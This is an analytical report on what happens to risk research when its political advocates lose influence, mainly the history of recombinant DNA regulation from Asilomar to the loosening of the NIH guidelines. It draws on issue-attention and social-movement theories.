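# What happens to risk research when its political advocates lose influence: recombinant DNA, nuclear arms control and environmental science

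## What is a risk research agenda, and how can its advocates lose influence?

A risk research agenda is the set of questions that a research community asks about a danger: how likely it is, how it would happen, and how people could prevent it. Such an agenda often develops alongside an advocacy wing, the people and groups who campaign for political control of the same danger through a law, a treaty or a regulator. Some of them are scientists who also do the research. Campaigns tend to be shorter than research careers, so researchers can still be working on a danger ten years later, after its campaigners have stopped campaigning or fallen out of favour.

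While the alliance lasts, researchers give advocates evidence that the danger is real, along with the authority that a physicist or a toxicologist has and a campaigner usually lacks. Advocates bring researchers attention and, with it, money from foundations and legislatures. They also create a demand for answers. A legislator who wants to limit a chemical has to know how much of it does harm, which leads to funding for studies that nobody would have done out of curiosity.

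The sociologist Scott Frickel defended this kind of alliance in an interview with Muehlhauser (2014), *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*. Frickel called it a mistake to think that the best new ideas drive science. In his view, ideas win when their champions build networks and alliances, and climate scientists, despite having good data and a theory to explain them, lost ground to opponents who organised first. Alliances can also harm a field. Frickel described later work by a colleague, Neil Gross, on how intellectual movements can give whole fields a reputation as liberal or conservative. A field with such a reputation is an easy target when the other side wins an election.

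### Three kinds of loss

The simplest way for advocates to lose is for their bill or campaign to fail. Researchers then don't get the mandate it would have given them, but their laboratories, grants and existing rules may stay much the same.

Advocates can also lose influence when public attention fades. Political salience, the attention that voters, legislators and the press give an issue, is different from support for acting on it. Resources for the Future's *Environment an enduring concern* reviewed a decade of opinion polls and found that pollution had largely vanished from the problems people named as the country's biggest, while support for environmental protection had held up. As attention fades, the demand for answers gradually disappears without anybody deciding that the research should stop.

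Finally, opponents of control can take office and use its powers against the research or the rules based on it, which this report calls "backlash". They can cut a budget, dismiss staff or change what counts as admissible evidence, all within months. This is easier when the public pays little attention to the issue. Bosso and Guber describe how a weak economy and the war on terrorism shielded President George W. Bush from public disapproval of his environmental record.

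Recombinant DNA research is the case in which legislation failed. The technique joins pieces of DNA from different organisms, usually to copy them inside a bacterium. Biologists themselves warned about its risks in 1974 and agreed on precautions at the Asilomar conference in California in 1975. From 1976 they worked under guidelines from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). In 1977 and 1978, Congress debated bills to regulate the research but passed none.

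Nuclear arms control is an example of advocates losing influence as attention fades. The freeze campaign, which wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, peaked in 1982 and 1983 and had lost most of the public's attention by the later 1980s. The case doesn't isolate the effect of fading attention, because Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze, was president throughout.

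American environmental science is the case of repeated backlash. Between 1981 and 2026, opponents of regulation won control of the White House or Congress several times and lost it in between. Advocates had already won a great deal in the 1970s, including the Environmental Protection Agency and most of the major statutes, so hostile governments had something to dismantle.

Because each kind of loss has only one main case, differences between the cases could come from how the advocates lost influence or from the science itself. Recombinant DNA and nuclear weapons, for example, pose different research problems under any government.

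### Signs of institutionalisation and of narrowing

Research or oversight has become institutionalised when it no longer needs a campaign to keep it going. One sign is a legal mandate, meaning a statute or binding rule that requires somebody to do the work. Another is a protected budget, which arrives each year without a new political fight, perhaps from an endowment or a levy. Protection is a matter of degree, since a determined legislature can cut any public budget. A third sign is permanent posts, along with training for the people who will fill them. The last is an obliged user, someone who must consult the results before acting, such as a regulator who cannot set a limit without a risk estimate. Obliged users are valuable to a field with few political allies because they have their own reasons to want the research to continue.

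Narrowing is the loss of questions from the original agenda. Counting the lost questions is not much use by itself, because a question can disappear for good or bad reasons. Researchers may have answered it, which is a success. They may have abandoned it because the money ran out or nobody could make progress. Or they may have replaced it with an easier one, asking "at what dose do rats develop tumours?" instead of "will this factory harm the people who live beside it?" Replacement is the hardest of these to spot from outside, because papers continue to appear under the old heading.

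A field can score high on institutionalisation and on narrowing at once, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a mountainous country builds large dams, and that geologists begin to suspect that filling the reservoirs sets off earthquakes. They ask five questions:

- How often does filling a reservoir cause an earthquake?
- How much shaking can a dam wall take?
- If one dam breaks, will the dams downstream break too?
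- Could the people in the valley get out in time?
- Would smaller dams supply the same power more safely?

A campaign takes up the issue, and parliament founds a Dam Safety Institute funded by a levy on electricity bills, with sixty permanent posts and a degree course at the national university. Operators may not fill a reservoir until the institute has certified the wall. The campaign dissolves after these measures are in place.

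Twenty years later the institute is thriving and shows all the signs of institutionalisation, but its staff work on only one of the original five questions. The certificate that guarantees the institute's future requires a single number, the shaking that the wall will withstand, so they work only on walls. They answered the question about earthquakes early on, replaced the one about dams downstream with a separate calculation for each dam, and have not looked at evacuation or smaller dams in years. A dozen retired geologists with no budget, by contrast, might keep working on all five questions.

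### What four theories predict

Social scientists have several accounts of what remains after public concern fades. Most of them deal with policies or social movements, so applying them to research sometimes extends them beyond their original subject.

The oldest is the issue-attention cycle. Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that American public attention to a domestic problem usually passes through five stages:

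1. Experts and interest groups worry about the problem while the public takes little notice.
2. Some dramatic event causes alarm, along with great confidence that society can fix the problem soon.
3. People come to see what a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements causing the trouble.
4. Discouraged, threatened or bored, they lose interest, often as another issue arrives.
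5. The problem enters a long twilight with occasional revivals.

Downs argued that organisations founded at the height of concern "almost always persist", and that problems that have been through the cycle continue to receive more attention and effort than problems the public has never discovered. On this account, research should fall from its peak but stay above its level before the alarm, and there is no particular reason to expect the research questions to change.

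Downs's example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, founded in 1964 to run much of President Johnson's War on Poverty. It still existed when Downs wrote, but Richard Nixon tried to dismantle it in 1973. The Reagan administration closed its successor agency in 1981, though most of the programmes continued inside another department.

Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested the idea on 2,071 changes to US federal organisations between 1933 and 1982. They sorted the changes into initiations, terminations (abolition without a replacement) and successions, in which a new body takes over similar problems or clients. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In five areas where they could compare activity before and after the peak, it averaged 66 per cent higher afterwards. Successions also made up a larger share of changes after the first burst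 of activity, rising in commerce from 38 per cent in the 1930s to 76 per cent in the 1940s.

That supports Downs's claim about persistence, but counting organisations is a coarse way to measure it. Peters and Hogwood acknowledge that an agency can keep its structure and change its work, as the Army Corps of Engineers did when it took up environmental concerns. Counting agencies also cannot show whether a research question has been lost.

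Peters and Hogwood also note that Downs left it unclear whether government acts before or after people realise what a solution would cost. If it acts before, there are already agencies with staff, and clients who often have a right to be consulted, by the time enthusiasm fades. The environmental statutes of the 1970s came early enough for this, but the recombinant DNA bills did not. Peters and Hogwood distinguish cycles that follow events, such as wars, from cycles that follow political priorities, as when environmental priorities changed between Presidents Carter and Reagan. A change of priorities can bring terminations and cutbacks that boredom alone might never have produced.

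The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones start from institutions, and their central concept is the policy monopoly. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains this as a stable set of conditions that control both how an issue is defined and who has access to the bodies that decide it. *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991), Baumgartner and Jones's proposal for their 1993 book, argues that short bursts of activity can shape policy for decades. It distinguishes issues that expand on a "wave of enthusiasm" from those that expand on a "wave of criticism". Civilian nuclear power went through both, as the promise of electricity too cheap to meter helped to build powerful institutions around the industry in the 1950s, and public distrust helped to break them up two decades later.

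A later chapter, *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics* (Baumgartner and Jones, 2000), shows the consequences for research most clearly. Governments usually create institutions when attention is high, and these institutions may be the most important legacy of that attention. But founders typically give an institution a partial mandate, covering only one side of a many-sided problem. Welfare agencies, for instance, distribute aid to poor people but are not asked to devise a different approach to poverty. The mandate also determines which kinds of information the staff must attend to first.

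This theory therefore predicts that an institution will both persist and narrow, as the Dam Safety Institute did. It dates the narrowing to the drafting of the mandate, when the advocates may still be at their most influential. Their later departure would then explain little, except perhaps why nobody widened the mandate afterwards. The institution is not necessarily permanent, because when attention shifts to a neglected side of the problem, rivals appear and may reorganise or displace it. Patashnik and Zelizer also warn against using any single variable to explain why some policies become embedded and others do not.

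The sociologist Verta Taylor studied movements that had to survive with very little institutional help. *Abeyance* (Taylor and Crossley, 2022) defines abeyance as a holding pattern in which a movement sustains itself in a hostile climate and links one period of mobilisation to the next. Taylor developed the idea in a 1989 study of the American women's movement. The National Woman's Party shrank from 60,000 members in the last years of the campaign for the vote to 1,400 by 1952, yet some of its members helped found the National Organization for Women in the 1960s.

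Kaftan (2020), in *The Turkish Women's Movement in Abeyance*, explains that in Taylor's account such a holding structure keeps activists in touch with one another, preserves a stock of goals and tactics, and maintains a shared identity with a sense of moral purpose. Taylor described these structures by how long members stay, how committed they are, how exclusive the group is, how centralised it is, and its culture.

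Applied to research, the theory predicts that a small, stubborn group will keep working on the original questions, including those no funder wants, and pass them on when interest returns. The research would not become very institutionalised, and its questions would narrow little. Kaftan reports two objections. Paul Bagguley argued that the theory fits formal organisations better than loose networks, which may cease to exist. Holland and Cable found that internal organisation mattered more than outside political conditions in a local American group.

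Kaftan's own case also suggests that a research community could stay together and still lose its harder questions. The Turkish Women's Union dissolved itself in 1935, after women had won the vote. People stayed active, but the women's associations of the following decades were mostly philanthropic or professional, and much of the political programme was gone.

In *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, Frickel and Gross (2005) study organised efforts within science to pursue a research programme against resistance from other scholars. They treat every such movement as temporary, and propose that one is more likely to arise when high-status scholars are dissatisfied with their field's prevailing ideas. It is more likely to succeed, they argue, when it has resources, places to meet recruits, and a way of presenting its ideas that fits colleagues' concerns. The basic resources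 are money and outlets for publication, and members eventually need secure academic posts as well.

On this account, public attention matters to research mainly because it brings jobs, grants and students. A field should survive the public's loss of interest if it has already secured these, but not if it still depends on the campaign for them. The need to win over colleagues could also narrow research without any government involvement, because researchers may drop questions their own discipline considers vague or unscientific, even when they have funding. The theory is less developed on what happens after a movement succeeds or fails. Frickel told Muehlhauser that he still wanted to see research on how these movements emerge and decline over the long run.

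When a question disappeared, and who dropped it, can help to tell these accounts apart. A question already missing from the founding mandate fits Baumgartner and Jones's account. If university departments dropped it while the mandate and budget stayed the same, the pressures Frickel and Gross describe are a more likely explanation. If a few people kept working on it for little or no pay when funding was scarce, that looks like abeyance. Downs's cycle is the hardest to test this way, because a smaller budget could end work on any of a field's questions or only slow work on all of them.

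## Why did Congress never regulate recombinant DNA research?

The bills of 1977 and 1978 grew out of a warning that biologists had given about their own work. The events behind that warning began with an experiment that Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned in 1971 and then postponed. Berg wanted to know whether a virus could carry a foreign gene into animal cells. According to Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), Berg and two co-workers planned to splice bacterial genes into the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus, and later put the hybrid DNA into the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which would copy it.

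SV40 causes tumours in hamsters and makes human cells in culture look like tumour cells. *E. coli* lives in the human intestine. If bacteria carrying SV40 genes escaped from a flask and settled in somebody's gut, they might multiply there and pass the genes to other bacteria and other people. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, heard about the plan and telephoned Berg in June 1971 to object. That autumn Berg put off the step involving *E. coli*. (The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* has a different version, in which Berg never meant to put the hybrids into bacteria and Pollack worried that they would get there by accident.)

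Nobody knew how likely such an accident was. Several million people had received polio vaccine contaminated with SV40, and the available records showed no change in their cancer rates. That was reassuring about the virus, but not necessarily about bacteria carrying its genes.

The technique soon became much easier. In 1972 biologists found that an enzyme called EcoRI cuts DNA, leaving "sticky" ends that join to any other DNA cut the same way. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen used it to combine two plasmids, small loops of DNA that bacteria can exchange, each carrying resistance to a different antibiotic. Boyer described the work in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a small annual research meeting. The participants voted to send the National Academy of Sciences a letter asking for a committee on the hazards, and to publish the letter.

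The Academy asked Berg to lead the committee. According to Time's *Doomsday*, Berg was shocked to learn that other scientists were requesting plasmids for the same kind of tumour virus experiment he had given up. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which called on scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment: giving bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins they did not already have, and linking DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They also asked the NIH director to set up a committee to write guidelines, find ways to limit the spread of the new molecules, and oversee experiments to measure the hazard.

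### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975 to decide whether to end the moratorium. Berg chose the participants, nearly all of them molecular biologists. Sixteen journalists could attend if they published nothing until the meeting was over. The scientists spent most of the time on technical talks and argued fiercely about how to classify one another's experiments. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers told them about negligence suits and suggested that the secretary of labor might gain authority over their laboratories. Fredrickson writes that this made them more determined to finish the job themselves. The next day they approved a provisional statement. Only four or five people voted against it, including James Watson and Cohen, who had both signed the 1974 letter. According to the history of science podcast Distillations, the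 scientists went home relieved, thinking they had escaped federal legislation, or "cops in the lab".

The main principle they agreed on was to match containment to the estimated risk of each experiment. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) applied this principle to DNA from different animals. It recommended that scientists copy mammal DNA only in weakened bacteria, in a laboratory with negative air pressure, because the DNA might include hidden viruses able to infect people. Frog DNA needed less containment. Some experiments, such as copying genes from highly dangerous pathogens, were too dangerous to do for the time being. The rules would be strict at first, and scientists would revise them as they learned more.

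Berg and colleagues also listed unanswered questions, including how well laboratory bacteria survive outside the laboratory and whether added DNA helps or hinders them. They gave research on these questions high priority, but noted that molecular biologists did not generally do such experiments and would need help from specialists in infection and ecology.

The day after the conference, the new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) of NIH met for the first time and adopted the statement as interim rules. NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976. Talbot (1983), in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, and the National Library of Medicine describe four levels of physical containment:

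- **P1:** standard practice in a hospital microbiology laboratory.
- **P2:** extra precautions, especially safety cabinets for certain operations.
- **P3:** inward air flow through the whole laboratory.
- **P4:** airtight cabinets that scientists reach into through glove ports, with airlocks and showers on the way out.

Biological containment had three levels, named after K-12, the strain of *E. coli* that most laboratories used. EK1 meant ordinary K-12, which is unlikely to colonise the human bowel. For EK2, scientists had to alter the strain so that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. EK3 used the same weakened bacteria, but researchers first had to confirm their safety by feeding them to animals. Each kind of experiment required a particular combination of physical and biological containment, such as P3 with EK2. An institutional biosafety committee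 at each university helped oversee the research.

NIH could enforce its guidelines by withholding grants, and other federal agencies soon adopted them, but a drug company that paid for its own research could ignore them. Closing that gap was the most widely accepted reason for a law.

### The critics

Scientists had already divided over who should make the rules. Science for the People, a left-wing organisation of scientists and others, sent an open letter to the Asilomar conference asking for the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. Its signers included geneticists and molecular biologists, but the conference never formally discussed it. Two members of the group, Park and Thacher (1977), went much further in *Dealing With Experts*, calling for popular control of science policy through unions and community organisations. They also asked who would profit from the technology,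 whether it would distract from the social causes of disease, and who would decide that a human difference was a genetic "defect".

Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, objected to the procedure NIH had followed. American law requires federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of major actions in advance, and NIH had issued its guidelines before completing an assessment. In May 1977 the group sued to stop all recombinant DNA research. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* describes the group's demand more narrowly, as a halt until NIH published a full environmental impact statement, which NIH did that October.

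The environmental groups Friends of the Earth and the Sierra Club also paid a Washington lobbyist to represent the Coalition for Responsible Genetic Research. The Coalition had more than 500 individual and group members when it launched in March 1977, and it called for a moratorium on gene splicing while the public debated the matter. It appeared that month at a National Academy of Sciences forum, and Park and Thacher count it among the "counter-forces" there, along with the Environmental Defense Fund.

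Erwin Chargaff, a prominent biochemist, objected to NIH as the regulator. He thought that an agency paying for most of the research had a conflict of interest in policing it, and that regulation by NIH would encroach on scientific freedom. Park and Thacher did not share his concern about freedom, but they agreed about the conflict of interest and compared NIH to the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The advocacy wing therefore agreed that NIH should not stay in charge but did not agree on who should replace it.

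### Cambridge decides for itself

The critics' best-known success was a local moratorium in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In the summer of 1976, residents learned that Harvard planned to build a P3 laboratory. Mayor Alfred Vellucci took up the issue, hundreds of people came to the hearings, and the city council barred P3 and P4 research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for about seven months.

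The city meanwhile appointed a review board of residents with no expertise in the subject. According to Talbot, its members included a nurse, an engineer, a social worker and a former mayor who owned a heating oil business. They heard more than 75 hours of testimony. In January 1977 they recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines, with some additions. Park and Thacher list stronger biosafety committees, monitoring for escaped organisms, local health studies and a citywide biohazards committee. In February the council rejected an indefinite ban on P3 and P4 work by a single vote, then passed an ordinance similar to the board's recommendations.

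This was a good result for public participation, since a lay board had mastered a technical dispute and reached a moderate decision. But the city had asked the board to consider only immediate threats to health and safety. Its members wrote that the controversy raised philosophical questions "that extend beyond the scope of our charge", including whether all knowledge is worth pursuing. Park and Thacher regretted that the board had not examined who would benefit from the technology, but thought no citizens' committee could have gone much further without an organised movement behind it.

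Cambridge also changed what many scientists wanted from Congress. If every city could write its own rules, a biologist's freedom to do research might depend on where the laboratory was. Some academic scientists and drug companies that had opposed any law now wanted a federal one to override local rules.

### The bills of 1977

Senator Dale Bumpers introduced the new Congress's first bill on recombinant DNA research in February 1977, and Representative Richard Ottinger introduced a companion bill in the House. A committee of federal agencies that funded or might regulate the research had concluded that only a statute could extend the guidelines to everyone. The Carter administration drafted a bill to do this, which Senator Edward Kennedy introduced on 1 April and then radically rewrote.

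In Kennedy's version, a national commission would license laboratories and inspect them. It could fine scientists up to $10,000 a day for each violation, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, an article hostile to the bill. The science journalist Walter Sullivan reported in *Legislative the Laboratories* that the president would appoint the commission's 11 members, six of whom must never have worked professionally in biological research. Local governments could still set stricter rules. Representative Paul Rogers proposed a milder system, in which the secretary of health, education and welfare would issue the regulations and local committees would do most of the enforcement.

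Accounts differ on how many bills there were. Talbot, an NIH official, counts 16 in the first session of the 95th Congress, which ran through 1977, and says that none reached the floor of either chamber. The National Library of Medicine gives "no fewer than twelve" for 1976 to 1979. Donald Fredrickson, the director of NIH from 1975 to 1981, counts 12 for the whole of the 95th Congress in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*. The dates don't explain the difference, because Talbot's count is the highest but covers the shortest period. Talbot may have counted every numbered bill, while the others counted repeated versions of a proposal only once. In March 1977 the House Subcommittee on Health and the Environment, which Rogers chaired, held a hearing on three separate bills, and in June Rogers introduced another, H.R. 7897. But this explanation is a guess, and Talbot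 calls the 16 bills "different".

### Why the bills failed

Lobbying by scientists probably did the most damage to the legislation in 1977. That June, 137 people signed a letter opposing it at the Gordon Conference, the annual meeting where scientists had raised the alarm four years earlier. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) recounts that New York's governor vetoed a restrictive state bill after biologists lobbied against it. One of them was Norton Zinder, who had signed the 1974 call for a moratorium. Kennedy put off action on the federal bill in September and soon withdrew his support. The Harvard Crimson's *Gene Envy* (1977) credited the researchers' campaign, and also reported that junior scientists at Harvard risked their careers if they criticised senior colleagues' work.

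But lobbying doesn't fully explain why Congress passed no law in 1978, when some of the most active lobbyists wanted one. Chira's *Red Tape and DNA*, a report from June of that year, describes how Harvard and two other universities formed a group called Friends of DNA, hired a lobbyist and sent a newsletter to about 75 universities. They wanted uniform national standards that would override stricter local ones. By then the House was considering a more modest measure. Zimmerman's *The Recombinant DNA Act*, a House staff paper, describes it as a two-year extension of the NIH safety requirements to all public and private work.

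Congress disagreed over whether federal law should override stricter local rules. When an amendment weakened the override in the House bill, Harvard withdrew its support. Harley Staggers, who chaired the full committee, asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a replacement, but Rogers then persuaded him to accept another version that restored the strong override. In the Senate, Kennedy supported the right of local governments to be stricter, though Senate aides told Chira that the Senate bill would probably fail without some override. The White House wanted a law but didn't want to undo what Cambridge had achieved. Staggers and Rogers also disliked each other, according to Xconomy. Chira reported that the House bill had left committee and would soon come to a vote, but it never did.

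NIH's preference for guidelines also mattered, though the agency did not oppose all legislation. Fredrickson's staff drafted the first and most modest bill, which was meant to be temporary and to override local rules. Fredrickson objected to rules that would be hard to change, since the science was moving quickly and NIH could revise guidelines without going back to Congress. But NIH had forgotten to include a procedure for revising them, and they barely changed for two and a half years. The guidelines still made it easier for legislators to do nothing, because most of the research already had rules. In the spring of 1978, Kennedy and Senator Adlai Stevenson asked the administration whether an existing public health law could extend those rules to the rest.

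Fear of the research was also fading. In June 1977 specialists meeting at Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that *E. coli* K-12 could not become an epidemic pathogen, and the Congressional Research Service (1982) reported that many people thought the early estimates of risk were exaggerated. Critics were suspicious of how NIH was using such findings. Jonathan King, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a member of Science for the People, told Chira that NIH was weakening its guidelines without scientific criteria, and that its director wanted the changes approved before a law took effect. Talbot, speaking for NIH, replied that the proposals were older than the bills then under consideration.

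The new evidence and the dispute over local rules probably combined to block legislation. An alarmed Congress might have forced Kennedy and Rogers to compromise. But by 1978 there had been no accident and the experts sounded calmer, so neither side had much to lose by holding out.

### Had the important questions already gone?

Fredrickson and Susan Wright, a historian of science, both took part in these events and wrote the two most detailed accounts of them. Fredrickson's agency kept control of the field because the bills failed. Wright taught at the University of Michigan and had helped start the local dispute over the university's plans for recombinant DNA research.

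Fredrickson thought that scientists had behaved honourably in the face of an uncertain risk, and that a "dangerous overreaction" followed. In this account, the great danger was that a patchwork of local and national rules would stifle the research. The main mistake at Asilomar and in the RAC was to consult too few experts on infection, who would have known how unlikely K-12 was to cause an epidemic.

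In *Molecular Politics* (1994), Wright argues that the biologists at Asilomar had limited the debate before Congress took it up, by treating the hazards as a technical problem and giving biomedical researchers the central role in decisions about it. Later policymakers inherited both assumptions. In an essay published online in 2016, *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*, Wright concludes that governments, companies, scientists and sections of the public settled the controversy by pressing their own interests, not by resolving the technical problems.

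There is good evidence that the organisers of the Asilomar conference limited its agenda. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) reports that the organisers knew many participants were worried about biological weapons, but excluded the subject because they expected it to cause alarm. They justified this by saying that the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already covered it. Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant, noticed that no ecologists with a global view were there. In *Taking responsibility* (2025), Hurlbut sees the conference's legacy in its model of scientific self-regulation more than in any particular rule.

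Wright's argument needs qualifying, because the Asilomar statement did look beyond the laboratory. It warned of serious problems if industry, medicine and agriculture used the technique on a large scale, and asked for research on how the organisms would survive in nature. But it left those questions for later and excluded others altogether, such as weapons and who should control the technology.

Wright's account also changes our estimate of what the critics lost when the bills were defeated. Park and Thacher, who wanted a broader debate than anyone else, observed that two of the bills before Congress would essentially have written the NIH guidelines into law. Such a law would have extended the rules to private companies, added penalties, and given biosafety research a legal mandate and a user obliged to draw on it. It would also have officially defined the problem as one of laboratory containment,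 much as Baumgartner and Jones would expect of a mandate drafted when attention is high. Kennedy's proposed commission, with its majority of non-biologists, might have taken up the questions that Asilomar left out, but scientists fought that proposal hardest.

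## What happened to biosafety research and oversight as the bills failed?

The failure of the bills left NIH in charge of recombinant DNA. It soon began relaxing its guidelines but never withdrew them, and local committees still apply them at universities across the country. Research into whether the technique was dangerous did not last as long. Its best-known results date from 1977 to 1979, and by mid-1981 NIH had stopped regulating most of the experiments this research was about.

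### Falmouth and the safety of one strain

The most urgent question was whether foreign DNA could make *E. coli* K-12 dangerous. About 80 per cent of recombinant DNA studies used that strain, according to Johnson's (1982) briefing for Congress, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*. Specialists discussed this question at the Falmouth workshop in June 1977. Talbot reports their consensus that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen.

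They had good reasons to think so. The foreign DNA in a typical experiment amounted to less than a thousandth of the bacterium's own. To cause disease, a bacterium has to survive in the body, get past its defences and do damage, which usually takes many genes working together. K-12 had spent decades in laboratories and survived poorly in the body. By that October, at least one of the biologists who had called for the 1974 moratorium was telling colleagues in writing that the risks now looked much smaller.

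But the workshop's conclusion applied to only one strain, K-12. Before revising its guidelines, NIH held further meetings on experiments with viruses and plant pathogens, which Falmouth had not settled. A finding about K-12 also could not show, on its own, that the strain would never pass a plasmid to a hardier bacterium in the gut. Accounts of the workshop also differ on how much it established. A strain that "cannot become an epidemic pathogen" might still make one laboratory worker ill, whereas Talbot's version rules out disease of any kind.

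Experience has since largely answered the question for K-12. Talbot wrote in 1983 that thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones over ten years, with no demonstrated hazard. That record is hard to reconcile with the fears of 1974, though it can't exclude a very rare harm or one that takes decades to appear.

### The polyoma experiments

Berg's original plan had raised a more specific worry, that bacteria carrying a tumour virus's genes might infect people. Virologists at NIH, including Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe, tested this with polyoma, a mouse virus that can cause tumours. They chose it partly because it infects mice easily. A blood test for antibodies shows whether a mouse has caught it, so even a rare infection should be detectable.

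NIH treated the work as highly dangerous. Time reported in 1977 that it would take place at the P4 level of containment, in a sealed white trailer parked behind barbed wire on the agency's grounds. NIH was also converting some old germ warfare laboratories at Fort Detrick in Maryland.

The virologists inserted polyoma DNA into either a plasmid or lambda, a virus that infects bacteria. They also varied the number of copies. Polyoma DNA is a closed loop, and a scientist has to cut it open to join it to either carrier, so a single inserted copy can't start an infection unless something cuts it out again and joins its ends. A dimer, which is two copies joined end to end, was the harsher test because it has a complete set of viral genes running across the join, and an animal cell can recombine the two copies to release a working loop.

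The team fed bacteria to some mice and injected them into others. They also injected mice with the recombinant DNA alone. *Science* published the results in two papers in 1979. Bacteria carrying single copies of the viral DNA did not infect the mice by either route. Cutting the viral DNA out of its plasmid with an enzyme made it infectious again, so copying it in bacteria had not disabled it. Dimers, which are two joined copies of the viral DNA, did cause some infections, but they were at least ten million times less infectious than polyoma virus itself.

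This was reassuring in a way that a simple failure to infect mice would not have been, because it compared the new hazard with a familiar one. It suggested that scientists who handled ordinary tumour viruses ran a far greater risk than those who copied the same viruses' genes in weakened bacteria, though it did not show that the new risk was zero.

### Did the virologists choose an easy test?

The main criticism of these experiments is that they did not use bacteria likely to thrive in the test animals, which would have been the obvious way to look for the worst case. Wright found the transcript of a 1976 meeting at which NIH virologists planned the work, and the environmental magazine Grist later described it. One speaker agreed that using known pathogens made more scientific sense, but said it would take them "politically in the wrong direction". Someone also said that harder tests might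 delay the experiments and keep the virologists from their own work. Somebody described the choice as "molecular politics, not molecular biology", and the group settled on a weakened strain.

The transcript is damaging because the people designing the test had an interest in its result and said so. The experiment still had value, because the guidelines of the time required weakened bacteria for work with tumour viruses, so the virologists were testing a system that scientists would really use. But NIH later let scientists do many more experiments in ordinary K-12 with lighter precautions, and results from a feebler strain were poorer evidence for that decision. The worst-case question of what would happen if a robust intestinal bacterium carried these genes had been replaced by the easier one of whether the approved bacteria were safe.

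Grist goes further and alleges concealment. It says that the weakened bacteria gave some animals tumours, and that these disturbing results never appeared in a major journal. The second claim is wrong. *Science*, a major journal, published the mouse experiments, including the infections from dimers, and a third paper in 1979 on whether the cloned DNA caused tumours in hamsters. *A cloned polyoma DNA fragment representing the 5' half of the early gene region is oncogenic*, another published study, describes cutting polyoma DNA into two fragments, copying each in a plasmid and testing both. Plasmid DNA with one of the fragments produced tumours in newborn hamsters and transformed rat cells in culture.

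In that study the tumours came from recombinant DNA, not from living bacteria that had colonised an animal. But the fear in 1974 was about bacteria that would multiply and spread. Cloned tumour genes could clearly still cause tumours, but that did not mean bacteria would deliver the genes.

Grist's argument about publicity is stronger. It quotes NIH's announcement at a 1979 press conference that "this form of research is perfectly safe". Experiments with one mouse virus and a few weakened hosts could not support such a broad statement.

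### A research programme with one customer

Talbot reports that in April 1979 NIH proposed a wider programme to assess the risks of recombinant DNA. The RAC reviewed the proposal, the public commented, and NIH issued a final plan that September. A workshop followed in April 1980. NIH proposed an update in September 1980, completed it in June 1981, and put out another proposed update for comment in December 1982.

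By then the programme had lost most of its practical purpose. Talbot writes that NIH's risk experiments provided part of the scientific support for relaxing the guidelines. The RAC therefore needed the results mainly to decide which restrictions it could safely remove. Once it had removed most of the restrictions, another experiment on K-12 would have changed very little.

No statute required research on the risks, and it had no separate budget that Congress or NIH had to renew. The failed bills might have changed this. Johnson notes that one proposal in Congress would have stopped all recombinant DNA research until a risk assessment was complete. That would have given molecular biologists a reason to want the assessment done. Without such a law, they could continue their work whether or not anyone studied the remaining risks.

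Stopping some of this work was reasonable, because the programme's central question, about K-12, had a good answer by the early 1980s. The case for stopping was much weaker for other organisms and for large-scale use.

### How the guidelines loosened

NIH issued its first major revision of the guidelines in December 1978. The revision generally lowered the required containment, exempted the experiments NIH considered least hazardous, and added a procedure for changing the guidelines. Anyone could propose a change. NIH would publish the proposal at least 30 days before a RAC meeting, the committee would debate it in public and vote, and an NIH official would then decide. After that, revisions came about every three months.

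The same document gave the critics some of what they had wanted, though the RAC began to give up its powers at almost the same time. The RAC had started with 14 scientists and had added two lay members in 1976. It now grew to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about fields such as law, public attitudes, the environment or occupational health. Each institutional biosafety committee had to include at least two people from outside the institution to represent the surrounding community's health and environmental interests.

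Johnson sets out the next steps:

- **January 1980:** NIH lowered physical containment for some experiments with K-12. Many scientists who used the strain now had to notify only their local committee, and no longer had to send NIH the details.
- **November 1980:** NIH lowered containment for additional host cells and changed the notification rules again.
- **July 1981:** NIH exempted research with K-12 and a few other hosts. The RAC had voted for the exemption after representatives of the local committees wrote to ask for it.

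According to Fredrickson's memoir, recombinant DNA took up at least half of the NIH director's time between 1976 and 1978. In June 1981 the job of approving changes to the guidelines passed to the head of one of NIH's institutes, which gives some indication of how far the issue had fallen in priority.

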